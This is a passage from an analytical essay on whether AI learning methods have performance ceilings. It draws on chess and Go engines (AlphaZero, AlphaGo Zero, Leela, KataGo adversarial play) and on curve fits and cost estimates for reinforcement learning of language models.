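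These players mostly had to work out for themselves why the machine's moves were good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach the ideas more directly. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to plans. They kept the patterns that helped another program choose AlphaZero's moves and contained information missing from human games.

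Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated three or four of these concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's move and calculations for each puzzle, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
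| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages make the results look more precise than they are, because each grandmaster had only 12 or 16 puzzles per phase. The group went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24, and the fourth grandmaster gained a single puzzle. The puzzles before and after the lesson were different, and no comparison group solved both sets without the lesson. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the study tested whether the grandmasters had learned to choose as AlphaZero does, not whether they won more games.

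Even so, a gain of this size after so few examples suggests that top players can absorb some of what AlphaZero knows. They did not always succeed. One concept involved giving up material for space and leaving the king less safe than usual. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson on this concept but rejected it in a similar position afterward. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, which Schut and colleagues suspect was due to habit.

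### Possible causes of the gap

A short life and a small working memory probably contribute to the human limit, along with how people learn and how fast they calculate.

A player who looked at one position a second for two hours would see 7,200 positions. At its fastest, Stockfish examines that many in about 14 millionths of a second. Its developers state that it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines, but such machines still examine positions far faster than a person can.

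Working memory limits how many continuations a player can keep in mind. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* reports that stronger chess players tend to have better short-term and working memory, process information faster, and do better at solving new problems. These correlations cover only the ordinary human range, so we can infer little from them about how well someone with a hundred times the memory would play.

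A human lifetime limits how many games a player can learn from. The player who was slowest to reach master level in the Buenos Aires study took 23,608 hours. If that player had spent all of those hours on four-hour games, they would have played about 5,900, whereas AlphaZero trained on tens of millions.

The learning rule is the cause that matters most for the analogy, and it is the hardest to isolate because researchers cannot give a person more speed, memory and years while leaving the way they learn unchanged. The four grandmasters in the experiment had missed most of AlphaZero's ideas despite decades of study, but learned some of them after seeing examples. Their brains could represent those ideas, although people had not discovered them through practice, which resembles a training limit. However, AlphaZero found the ideas with vastly more games and faster calculation, so a person with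 the same resources might have found them too.

Step 2 is therefore right that more hours alone would not close the gap, at least within a human lifetime. But the evidence does not show how much of the gap comes from learning and how much from computing, and steps 3 and 4 depend on the learning part.

### The pen-and-paper objection

Someone could object that engine-level chess is within human reach, since a person with pen, paper and unlimited time could carry out Stockfish's calculations.

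The obvious reply is that this person would have changed methods. What they had learned from playing chess would not matter, because someone who had never played could follow the same instructions and do just as well. The strength would come from the programmers who designed the search and the training that set the network's weights.

I think this reply works against the claim that practice can reach engine level.

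The gap between human players and engines supports the argument about AI less well, because human learning did eventually produce engine-level chess: people built machines that learn and calculate differently from them. An AI system that had stopped improving at some skill might likewise write a program that has the skill, or train another system to acquire it. Anyone who claims that present training can't reach a capability therefore has to say whether the tools a trained system can build for itself count.

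### Positions that humans judge better

People can judge some positions better than engines do. In a fortress, one side has less material, but the other cannot break through. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives an example in which White's extra pieces can achieve nothing while Black moves the king back and forth. A human can see that this is a draw, but Stockfish evaluated it as winning for White until its search reached the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

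According to a commenter on that essay, the weakness had lasted because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it does well enough in test games between versions, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them had not been worth the added complexity.

Examples like this one may now be out of date. The developers announced that Stockfish 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because it adjusts its scores according to patterns it finds during the search. They did not mention fortresses when they announced Stockfish 19. Anyone using a fortress as evidence of a blind spot should first try it on the current version.

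The ratings gap is compatible with such blind spots because ratings measure the results of whole games, and an engine that misjudges a rare kind of position can still win almost every time.

### From a human player to a learning method

The best human chess players gain little from further practice, yet they are still very far from the strongest possible play. So a plateau near the best human level doesn't show that a task has little room left for improvement.

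It is harder to infer a ceiling on a learning method from the human limit, which is the limit of one learner with a fixed brain and a short life. A small neural network would have a similar limit under almost any training rule, but with a larger budget, AI developers can use the same method to train a network ten times larger on ten times as much data.

Someone would have to run the human way of learning in much larger brains, with much more experience, to find out whether it can reach Stockfish's level. The team of grandmasters is the nearest human equivalent, but it adds people without giving any of them a larger brain.

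Engines also differ from people in speed, memory and experience, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of how they learn. Better evidence for step 3 would be two systems with similar computing resources but different learning methods, where one levelled off and the other kept improving.

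## Learning from human games and learning from self-play

DeepMind came close to making such a comparison in 2017, when it built AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes two neural networks with the same design. One learned to predict the moves in a collection of games between amateurs. The other started with random weights and learned only from games against itself. Both trained for about three days and used a search to choose their moves in games.

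### One design, two sources of games

The player trained on human games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play, overtook it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was also stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

The researchers also tested how well the networks predicted professionals' moves. The human-trained network did best, although it was the weaker player. Its first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network and 51.3% for a larger self-play network trained for 40 days. According to the paper's table of errors, the self-play network was better at predicting who won the professional games, but the paper's text reports the opposite.

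Silver and colleagues show the human-trained player's rating only on a graph, but they give figures for the main versions of AlphaGo:

| Program | Learned from | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Self-play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then self-play | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, then self-play | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Self-play | 3,055 |

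The comparison between the two three-day networks is not quite fair, because self-play used far more computing. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and ran 1,600 simulations before each move. If the games averaged 200 moves, that makes roughly 1.6 trillion simulations, none of which were needed to train the other network on human games. The experiment therefore can't show which source of games is better for the same amount of computing. However, self-play can keep using extra computing to generate new games, whereas the supply of human games would not have grown.

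AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, except that it began by imitating human games and had some handcrafted inputs. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, so starting from human play had not limited it to human level. AlphaGo Zero later beat it by 89 games to 11, about what their 327-point rating difference predicts. Some of that difference may come from the handcrafted inputs rather than the human games.

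AI models are now trained in the same order as AlphaGo Master, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. Even if imitation alone could not exceed human level, step 3 would still need a reason why the reinforcement stage could not do so.

### How self-play improves a network

AlphaGo Zero's training repeats four steps.

1. The network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, along with a value, which estimates who will win.
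2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs 1,600 simulations. Each follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated, gets the network's value for it, and uses that value to update the average for every move along the line.
3. The program plays one of the moves that the search visited most. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
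4. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its values move closer to the actual results. The new network then guides the next games.

During a simulation, the search always follows the move with the highest total of Q + U. Q is the move's average value so far, and U is a bonus for exploring:

U = c · P · √(N_total) / (1 + N)

Here P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the sum of N over all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The bonus is large for a move with a high P that the search has rarely tried. As the search tries the move more often, the bonus shrinks and the move's average value matters more.

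Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a flaw in the first move and splits its 1,600 visits among the three moves as 400, 1,100 and 100. Training then pushes the probabilities towards 25%, 69% and 6%. The next time a similar position comes up, the network will favour the second move immediately, and the search can use its visits to look further ahead.

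Search makes the player much stronger than the network alone, by over 2,100 rating points in the 40-day version. The network therefore has a better player to imitate, and that player improves whenever the network does. Human players don't set the level of play, but this kind of training requires exact rules and a clear result. It can stall if the search no longer finds better moves than the network does, or if the network is too small to learn what the search finds.

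### Where AlphaZero levelled off

AlphaZero applied almost the same loop to chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), trained it for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, which took about nine hours on thousands of specialized chips. It overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after 300,000 steps, or four hours, and its rating changed little after that.

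The final match suggests that the last five hours of training added little. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, drew 839 and lost 6, a score of 57.45%, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 Elo points. This is only a rough guide to the gain, because the researchers measured the training curve at one second per move and played the match at three hours per game. A year earlier, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) had reported a shorter match, played at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, a lead of about 100 Elo points.

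The order in which AlphaZero learned things fits this curve. According to *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), it learned the basic values of the pieces between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and recognizable openings between 25,000 and 60,000. It then refined its openings slowly over hundreds of thousands of steps.

Independent training runs reached similar levels, so the flattening was not just bad luck. But it may have been a limit of that one network rather than of self-play. Neumann and Gros tested this in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) by training AlphaZero-style players of different sizes on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago, until they stopped improving. The final ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of weights, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and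 Zipf's Law* (2024) describes a similar result for Hex, where ratings rose with the logarithm of training compute. In these games, the same method reached a higher plateau with a bigger network.

In chess, the best evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a new network on games from a 2024 self-play run whose strength had levelled off. The network takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and adjusts how strongly it connects them according to the position. Leela was more than 100 points stronger with this network than with an older type of about the same size. A new type of network counts as a new learning method here, so a better method did raise the plateau, though by a modest amount.

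Leela has since beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments, but it is not clearly the stronger engine. In April 2026, one rating list had Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

### Can imitation surpass the people it copies?

AlphaGo Zero's human-trained rival fell behind, but this does not show that an AI trained by imitation can't surpass its teachers. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such an AI can surpass them.

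Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who spent years recording the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Johannes Kepler later used these records to discover that planets move in ellipses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained only on texts written up to 1601, none of which mention Brahe. It has to predict each number in his journal. It would do better if it could work out where Mars was going to be, so training would strengthen any part of the network that helped it do so. With enough training, it might discover laws of planetary motion that Brahe, the man it was imitating, did not know.

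The example works because the sky determined Brahe's numbers. Human writing contains many records of things the writers could not predict or explain, including experimental results, prices and the outcomes of games. A model trained to predict these records can learn from the world through what people wrote down.

A chess move is different because it comes from the player's own judgment. When a player is about to blunder, a perfect predictor of that player predicts the blunder. Predicting which mistake is likely may require understanding the position better than the player does, but the predictor will not play any better unless something makes it use that understanding. Monroe and colleagues also trained Maia-3, a successor to the Maia networks. It matches 57.1% of human players' moves, and higher accuracy would make it a better model of those players but not necessarily a stronger player.

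The Brahe argument also concerns what training could reach in principle. A network might predict the journal quite well by extending past patterns, and gradient descent might never find the underlying law, just as it can miss parity. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention studies in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. When they drafted the page in early 2025, they thought language models could not quite surpass their human teachers. They later added that AIs had started to do new mathematical work. Developers train such systems by reinforcement as well as imitation, so these results do not show how far imitation alone would have gone.

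### When averaging out mistakes helps

Chess offers a more direct test. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on games from the website Lichess, using only games between players rated below a certain limit. The models received each game as text, without a board or the rules, and learned to predict what came next. They then played 100 games against each of three weakened versions of Stockfish.

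The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not play better than they did.

The improvement depends on how the model turns its predictions into moves. If it plays each move as often as it predicts a human would, its play is an average of the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, its expected result can then be no better than that of the best player among them, because an average of scores can't exceed the highest one.

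A setting called temperature, τ, changes this by raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. Close to 0, the model almost always plays the most likely move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

Suppose that 40% of players would find the best move in a position, and 10% would make each of six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and plays the best move 73% of the time. Close to 0, it plays the best move nearly 100% of the time, although most of the players would miss it.

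Voting makes play worse when most players share a mistake. If 55% would fall for a trap and 45% would avoid it, the model falls for it every time at a temperature close to 0. More games by the same players would only make the model's estimate of those percentages more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model did not improve on its teachers. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but a player rated 1500 may not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. In common positions, the stronger groups of players varied less in their choice of moves. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, partly because the comparison had to leave out most positions after the opening, which appeared only once.

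For the model trained on the weakest players, choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning from a given position by about two percentage points on average. Much of the gain came from a few positions where the model avoided a serious mistake.

More data or a better-fitting model would not raise this method's ceiling, because the theory already assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit it perfectly. The model would still make the errors that most of the players share. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

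### Learning from an engine's evaluations

An imitator can also learn from a better teacher. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from Lichess but ignored the quality of the players' moves. They had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position and estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

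They trained networks with up to 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a network scores each legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without searching further ahead.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. The Lichess figure is higher than Carlsen's record but not directly comparable, because it is on a different scale. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that online ratings run well above ordinary tournament ratings for players of equal strength. They call the level "master" rather than "grandmaster" because no network of this kind had been tested in slow games.

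In a tournament between programs, the network was rated 2299 and its teacher, Stockfish with a twentieth of a second per legal move, was rated 2711. With that gap, the network would score about 8.5 points in 100 games against its teacher. It had learned much of what Stockfish finds by searching, but it was still well short of Stockfish's strength at that time limit.

A larger network may not close the gap. In that tournament, going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 points, and doubling to 270 million added another 40. But *CHSM8* (2026) tested the same networks in games against Stockfish and rated the 136-million one higher, at 2584 compared with 2505 for the larger one. This reversal makes it hard to tell how much the last doubling helped. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that better network designs might be needed instead of larger networks.

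Later work supports them on this point. Monroe and colleagues trained a 191-million-weight network on games that Leela had played with search. On a scale that fixes DeepMind's largest network at 2299, theirs reached 2374 when it picked a move directly and 2466 when it scored every legal move first. When picking directly, it used less than a fiftieth as much computation per move as DeepMind's network.

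Miłosz and colleagues then tried to improve this network through self-play without search. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, but this estimate is probably too high because they selected that version from many attempts. It learned to solve puzzles where the original network had ranked the right move second or third, but none where the original had given the right move less than about a 5% chance.

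That run was very short, using about 2 million positions compared to AlphaZero's 2.9 billion. It also had no stronger player to learn from, which search provides in AlphaZero's training. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about how much self-play could improve the network in the long run.

The same experiment shows that a narrow measure can be misleading. When the researchers trained a copy on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points.

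These networks' skill may also be specific to ordinary chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that DeepMind's largest network drops towards amateur level in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in unfamiliar places.

Ruoss and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, used games played by ordinary people on Lichess. Ruoss's networks were larger and received the board position directly, so comparing the two experiments does not isolate the effect of training on an engine's evaluations. But Ruoss's results show that positions from mediocre games are enough to train a strong player when an engine evaluates them. A limit caused by human feedback therefore does not apply to neural networks or gradient descent in general.

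### What self-play can miss

Self-play also has weaknesses, and the clearest example comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program as of 2024, learns in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues beat KataGo by training an opponent specifically to exploit a fixed copy of it. The opponent was not good at Go in general, but it led KataGo into positions where it made disastrous mistakes, most of them involving groups of stones that form a ring. People could learn the same trick.

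Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was to start some of KataGo's self-play games from positions like those in the known attacks, which KataGo's developer had been doing since late 2022. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was to build a Go program with a different type of network.

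The first two defences worked well against the attacks that KataGo had trained on, but newly trained opponents still won most of their games. Training these opponents took only a fraction of the computing used to train KataGo. The program with a different type of network lost to the same kind of attack, so the original network design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may never explore certain positions.

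The latest version they tested, from May 2024, was stronger than the earlier ones and had trained for longer on positions from known attacks. A new opponent still won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo searched about a thousand times more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Results for newer KataGo networks would be needed to say whether the weakness remains.

This looks more like a limit of the training than of what the network can represent. KataGo's network could learn to handle the attacks it had seen, but the training did not produce a general defence. Its rating did not reflect the problem because few opponents reached such positions. Human players find the variants about equally easy to defend against, and an expert can explain the defence to a beginner.

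## Ceilings fitted to reinforcement learning runs

Researchers can train a board-game program until it stops improving. Doing this with a large language model costs far more, so they often stop while the model is still improving and estimate where it would have levelled off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made such estimates for RLVR by fitting a curve to each training run. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and is the most direct attempt to measure the ceiling of a training method for language models.

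### The curve

In most of the experiments, the researchers trained a model with eight billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems. At each step, the model usually made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, and training made the attempts that scored above the average for their problem more likely and the others less likely. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested the model on 1,000 problems held out of training, again with 16 attempts each. The pass rate R is the share of attempts on this test that were correct.

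Khatri and colleagues modelled the pass rate as

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R0 is the pass rate before it begins. A is the ceiling, which R approaches as C grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, since the denominator is then 2. B controls how steeply the curve rises. At ten times Cmid, the model has made 91% of its gain if B is 1, and 99% if B is 2. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

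Suppose two training recipes both start from a pass rate of 0.20. Recipe X has A = 0.50, B = 2 and Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours. Recipe Y has A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 3,000 GPU-hours. At 1,000 GPU-hours, X has made half of its total gain, so its pass rate is 0.20 + 0.30/2 = 0.35, while Y's pass rate is 0.20 + 0.40/(1 + 3) = 0.30.

| GPU-hours | Recipe X | Recipe Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
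| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Y overtakes X at about 8,500 GPU-hours. A developer who compared the recipes at 1,000 GPU-hours would pick X and gain almost nothing from the last 90,000 hours of a long run. Real recipes cross too. Runs that used more attempts per update did worse at first but ended up higher.

### What raised the ceiling

One of the largest effects came from reducing a rounding problem. Some chips generate attempts while others update the weights. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the training rule depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Using more precise, 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

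The loss, the formula that determines how the weights change, also affected the ceiling. In a popular version called DAPO, a token stops influencing the update if its probability has moved too far since the model generated it. A newer version, CISPO, limits such a token's influence but doesn't remove it. Switching from DAPO to CISPO raised the ceiling considerably. So did adjusting DAPO's cutoff, although the ceiling fell again when the cutoff was too loose.

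The researchers then combined the best choices into a recipe they called ScaleRL, which uses only techniques that already existed. They varied the size of the model, the length of its attempts and the number of attempts per update:

| Run | Ceiling A | Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8-billion-weight model | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer attempts (about 32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
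| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

The larger model raised the ceiling about as much as the precision fix had, and it passed the smaller model's level with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Using a larger model of a similar kind or letting it write longer attempts does not change the learning method as defined here, so A is the ceiling of one model trained in one way, not of RLVR as a method.

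Other choices mostly changed how fast a run approached its ceiling. These included how to average the loss over attempts, how to scale the rewards, and whether to penalize long answers. The paper is inconsistent about a few choices. For example, its summary lists how training problems are selected among the choices that mainly affect speed, but in one experiment the ceiling rose when the researchers dropped problems the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

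The effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues took ScaleRL, reverted one choice at a time to its original version, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted ceilings were all within about 0.02 of one another, the estimated margin of error. Even returning to DAPO or removing the precision fix made little difference to the ceiling of the eight-billion-weight model.

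Instability in the early recipes is probably part of the explanation. The baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of its attempts were running past the length limit. The training rule caused the problem, as it did with the simulated ant. The baseline's ceiling of 0.52 was therefore extrapolated from a short run, and the recipe might never have held that level.

### How well early fits predicted a long run

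The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, or about seven weeks on 80 chips. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed that curve closely. A curve fitted to the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655.

This was an easier test than it sounds, because the run had already flattened by the halfway point. With the fitted values (B = 1.70 and Cmid = 10,909), the run had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000. The second half could add at most three percentage points to the score, so a forecast of no improvement would have been close.

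The estimated ceiling depended on the choice of formula. Researchers usually describe pretraining with a power law, which here would be R = A − D/C^B, where D is another constant. Fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem on every attempt. Without the data before 5,000 GPU-hours, it gave 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times, and the run leveled off near 0.65. However, the S-curve's fitting procedure considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so its estimate could not have been as far off as 1.0.

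*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same formula to self-play and tests how sensitive the fits are to the data used. The fits stayed stable when the researchers removed the last 10%, 20% or 30% of a run. When they repeatedly dropped a random half of the data, the fitted ceilings had a standard deviation of only 1.1%. They still treat the curve as an additional way to compare algorithms, not a replacement for long runs.

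### One model, one dataset, one test

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data, and A describes performance on problems similar to the training problems. The same run can level off at different times on different tests. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising.

For this reason, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) treats the formula as a way to interpret results, not a universal law. A higher benchmark score could mean the ceiling has risen, the model is approaching the same ceiling faster, or the measurement has changed.

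The pass rate may have flattened so far below 1 partly because the training rule compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, their scores all equal the average, and the model learns nothing from them. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 1.6% of its groups of 16 will contain a success. The model could still learn to solve such a problem, but it would see it many times before getting any useful feedback.

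### Why short runs cannot reveal a ceiling

Most reinforcement learning runs end well before they flatten. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found this when they trained small language models on chess puzzles. Their data did not pin down A for most models, so they used a straight line in the logarithm of compute:

R = a + b · log10(C)

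Every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, b, to the pass rate. This line approximates a short stretch of the S-curve. Shen and colleagues show that the S-curve's slope at any point is

b = B · ln(10) · (R − R0)(A − R) / (A − R0)

The slope is small near the start and near the ceiling, and largest halfway between them. For recipe Y at its midpoint, where R is 0.40, it comes to 0.23. A straight line through that point with that slope gives these predictions:

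| GPU-hours | Recipe Y | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours, the two curves differ by little more than 0.01, which ordinary noise could hide. Someone with data only from that range could not tell whether the recipe would level off at 0.60 or go on to solve nearly everything.

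Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their 20-million-weight models, and they expected larger ones to need about ten times more reinforcement learning compute per run. The ten ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, even though the models were the same size and had the same kind of reinforcement learning. Models with better pretraining had higher ceilings. Current AI training includes both stages, so a plateau in reinforcement learning may be partly due to the amount of pretraining before it.

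Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two formulas by fitting both to the first 200 steps of two runs and then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over those first 200 steps, the S-curve and the line were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the results for a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the line, while those for a model trained on mathematics and programming flattened, closer to the S-curve.

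Some of the fitted ceilings were clearly meaningless. For the mathematics-only model, the fitted ceilings on two benchmarks reached 1.000, the highest value allowed. For the other model, the same test scores on a programming benchmark gave a ceiling of 0.485 when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 0.380 when it was measured in training steps. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas are good approximations over a limited range, so a close fit within that range is little help in choosing between them.

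This problem affects the short comparisons by Khatri and colleagues, including the one that produced the 0.52 figure, much more than their longest run, which continued well past the bend.

### Larger runs and other measures

Companies now spend more on reinforcement learning than these experiments cost. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, puts the cost of reinforcement learning at $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one, with thousands of chips working on a single run. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, $2.6 million would buy about 870,000 GPU-hours, nearly nine times as many as the longest ScaleRL run used.

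The report describes clear benefits from the extra compute. But the developers also expanded the range of tasks and spent more compute on grading, so the improvement does not show what longer training alone would have achieved. Cheng and colleagues mention another large example, Meta's Muse Spark, whose training scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. That is evidence against a ceiling within the range Meta covered, but the scores could still level off with more steps.

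Whether a run appears to reach a ceiling also depends on the measure. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, while an Elo rating has no maximum. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning outside language models, reports that an Elo-style measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and that the researchers could use this line to predict performance at up to a hundred times more compute. The limit of 1 does not explain the ScaleRL plateau near 0.65, though, because about a third of the attempts were still failing.

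### When cost becomes the limit

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning of language models is close to a budget limit, which would apply even if performance never leveled off.

Ord starts with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times more compute when answering raised the model's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% would require 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

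Taken literally, the o1 figures imply a factor closer to 4,000, because each hundredfold increase adds 33 points, slightly more than half of 60. But a later chart covering both o1 and its successor o3 shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which supports the rounder number.

Ord then estimates how much more reinforcement learning it would take to match one of the jumps from GPT-1 to GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, where each model used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that 100 times more training compute improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more compute when it runs. Reinforcement learning again needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so matching the jump would take 1,000,000 times more of it.

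Early increases in reinforcement learning compute added little to total training compute because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, or about 9%. If it already uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point by July 2025. Ord calculates that a further millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning beyond GPT-5 before further increases required much more total compute.

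A companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), suggests a reason why reinforcement learning takes so much compute. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model perhaps three bits of new information. A pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit per attempt, and only if the model succeeds about half the time. At a success rate of 1%, each result gives about 0.08 bits. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. The essay notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, that some bits are more useful than others, and that giving credit for partial success could supply more information.

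This can't fully explain the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning needed 30,000 times more compute at every stage, the line on Ord's chart would move to the right but stay just as steep. For the slope to fall, each unit of compute has to yield less and less information as training goes on. That could happen if the model's attempts keep getting longer.

### Replies to the cost estimate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that longer thinking is often a cheaper way to improve performance on tasks the model can already solve. But it recommends caution about the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on charts with no absolute compute numbers. The slope also depends on the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, a widely used older method, although the training runs were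 much smaller than those for o1 or o3.

Small changes in slope greatly change Ord's result because it is measured in factors of ten. If a better recipe doubled the slope, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000, and the million-fold figure would fall to 1,000. Both increases would still be expensive, but a company could plan for the hundredfold one. Ord's estimate is therefore best read as how much more reinforcement learning the o1 and o3 recipes would need. A better recipe can move this kind of limit a long way without a fundamentally new learning method.

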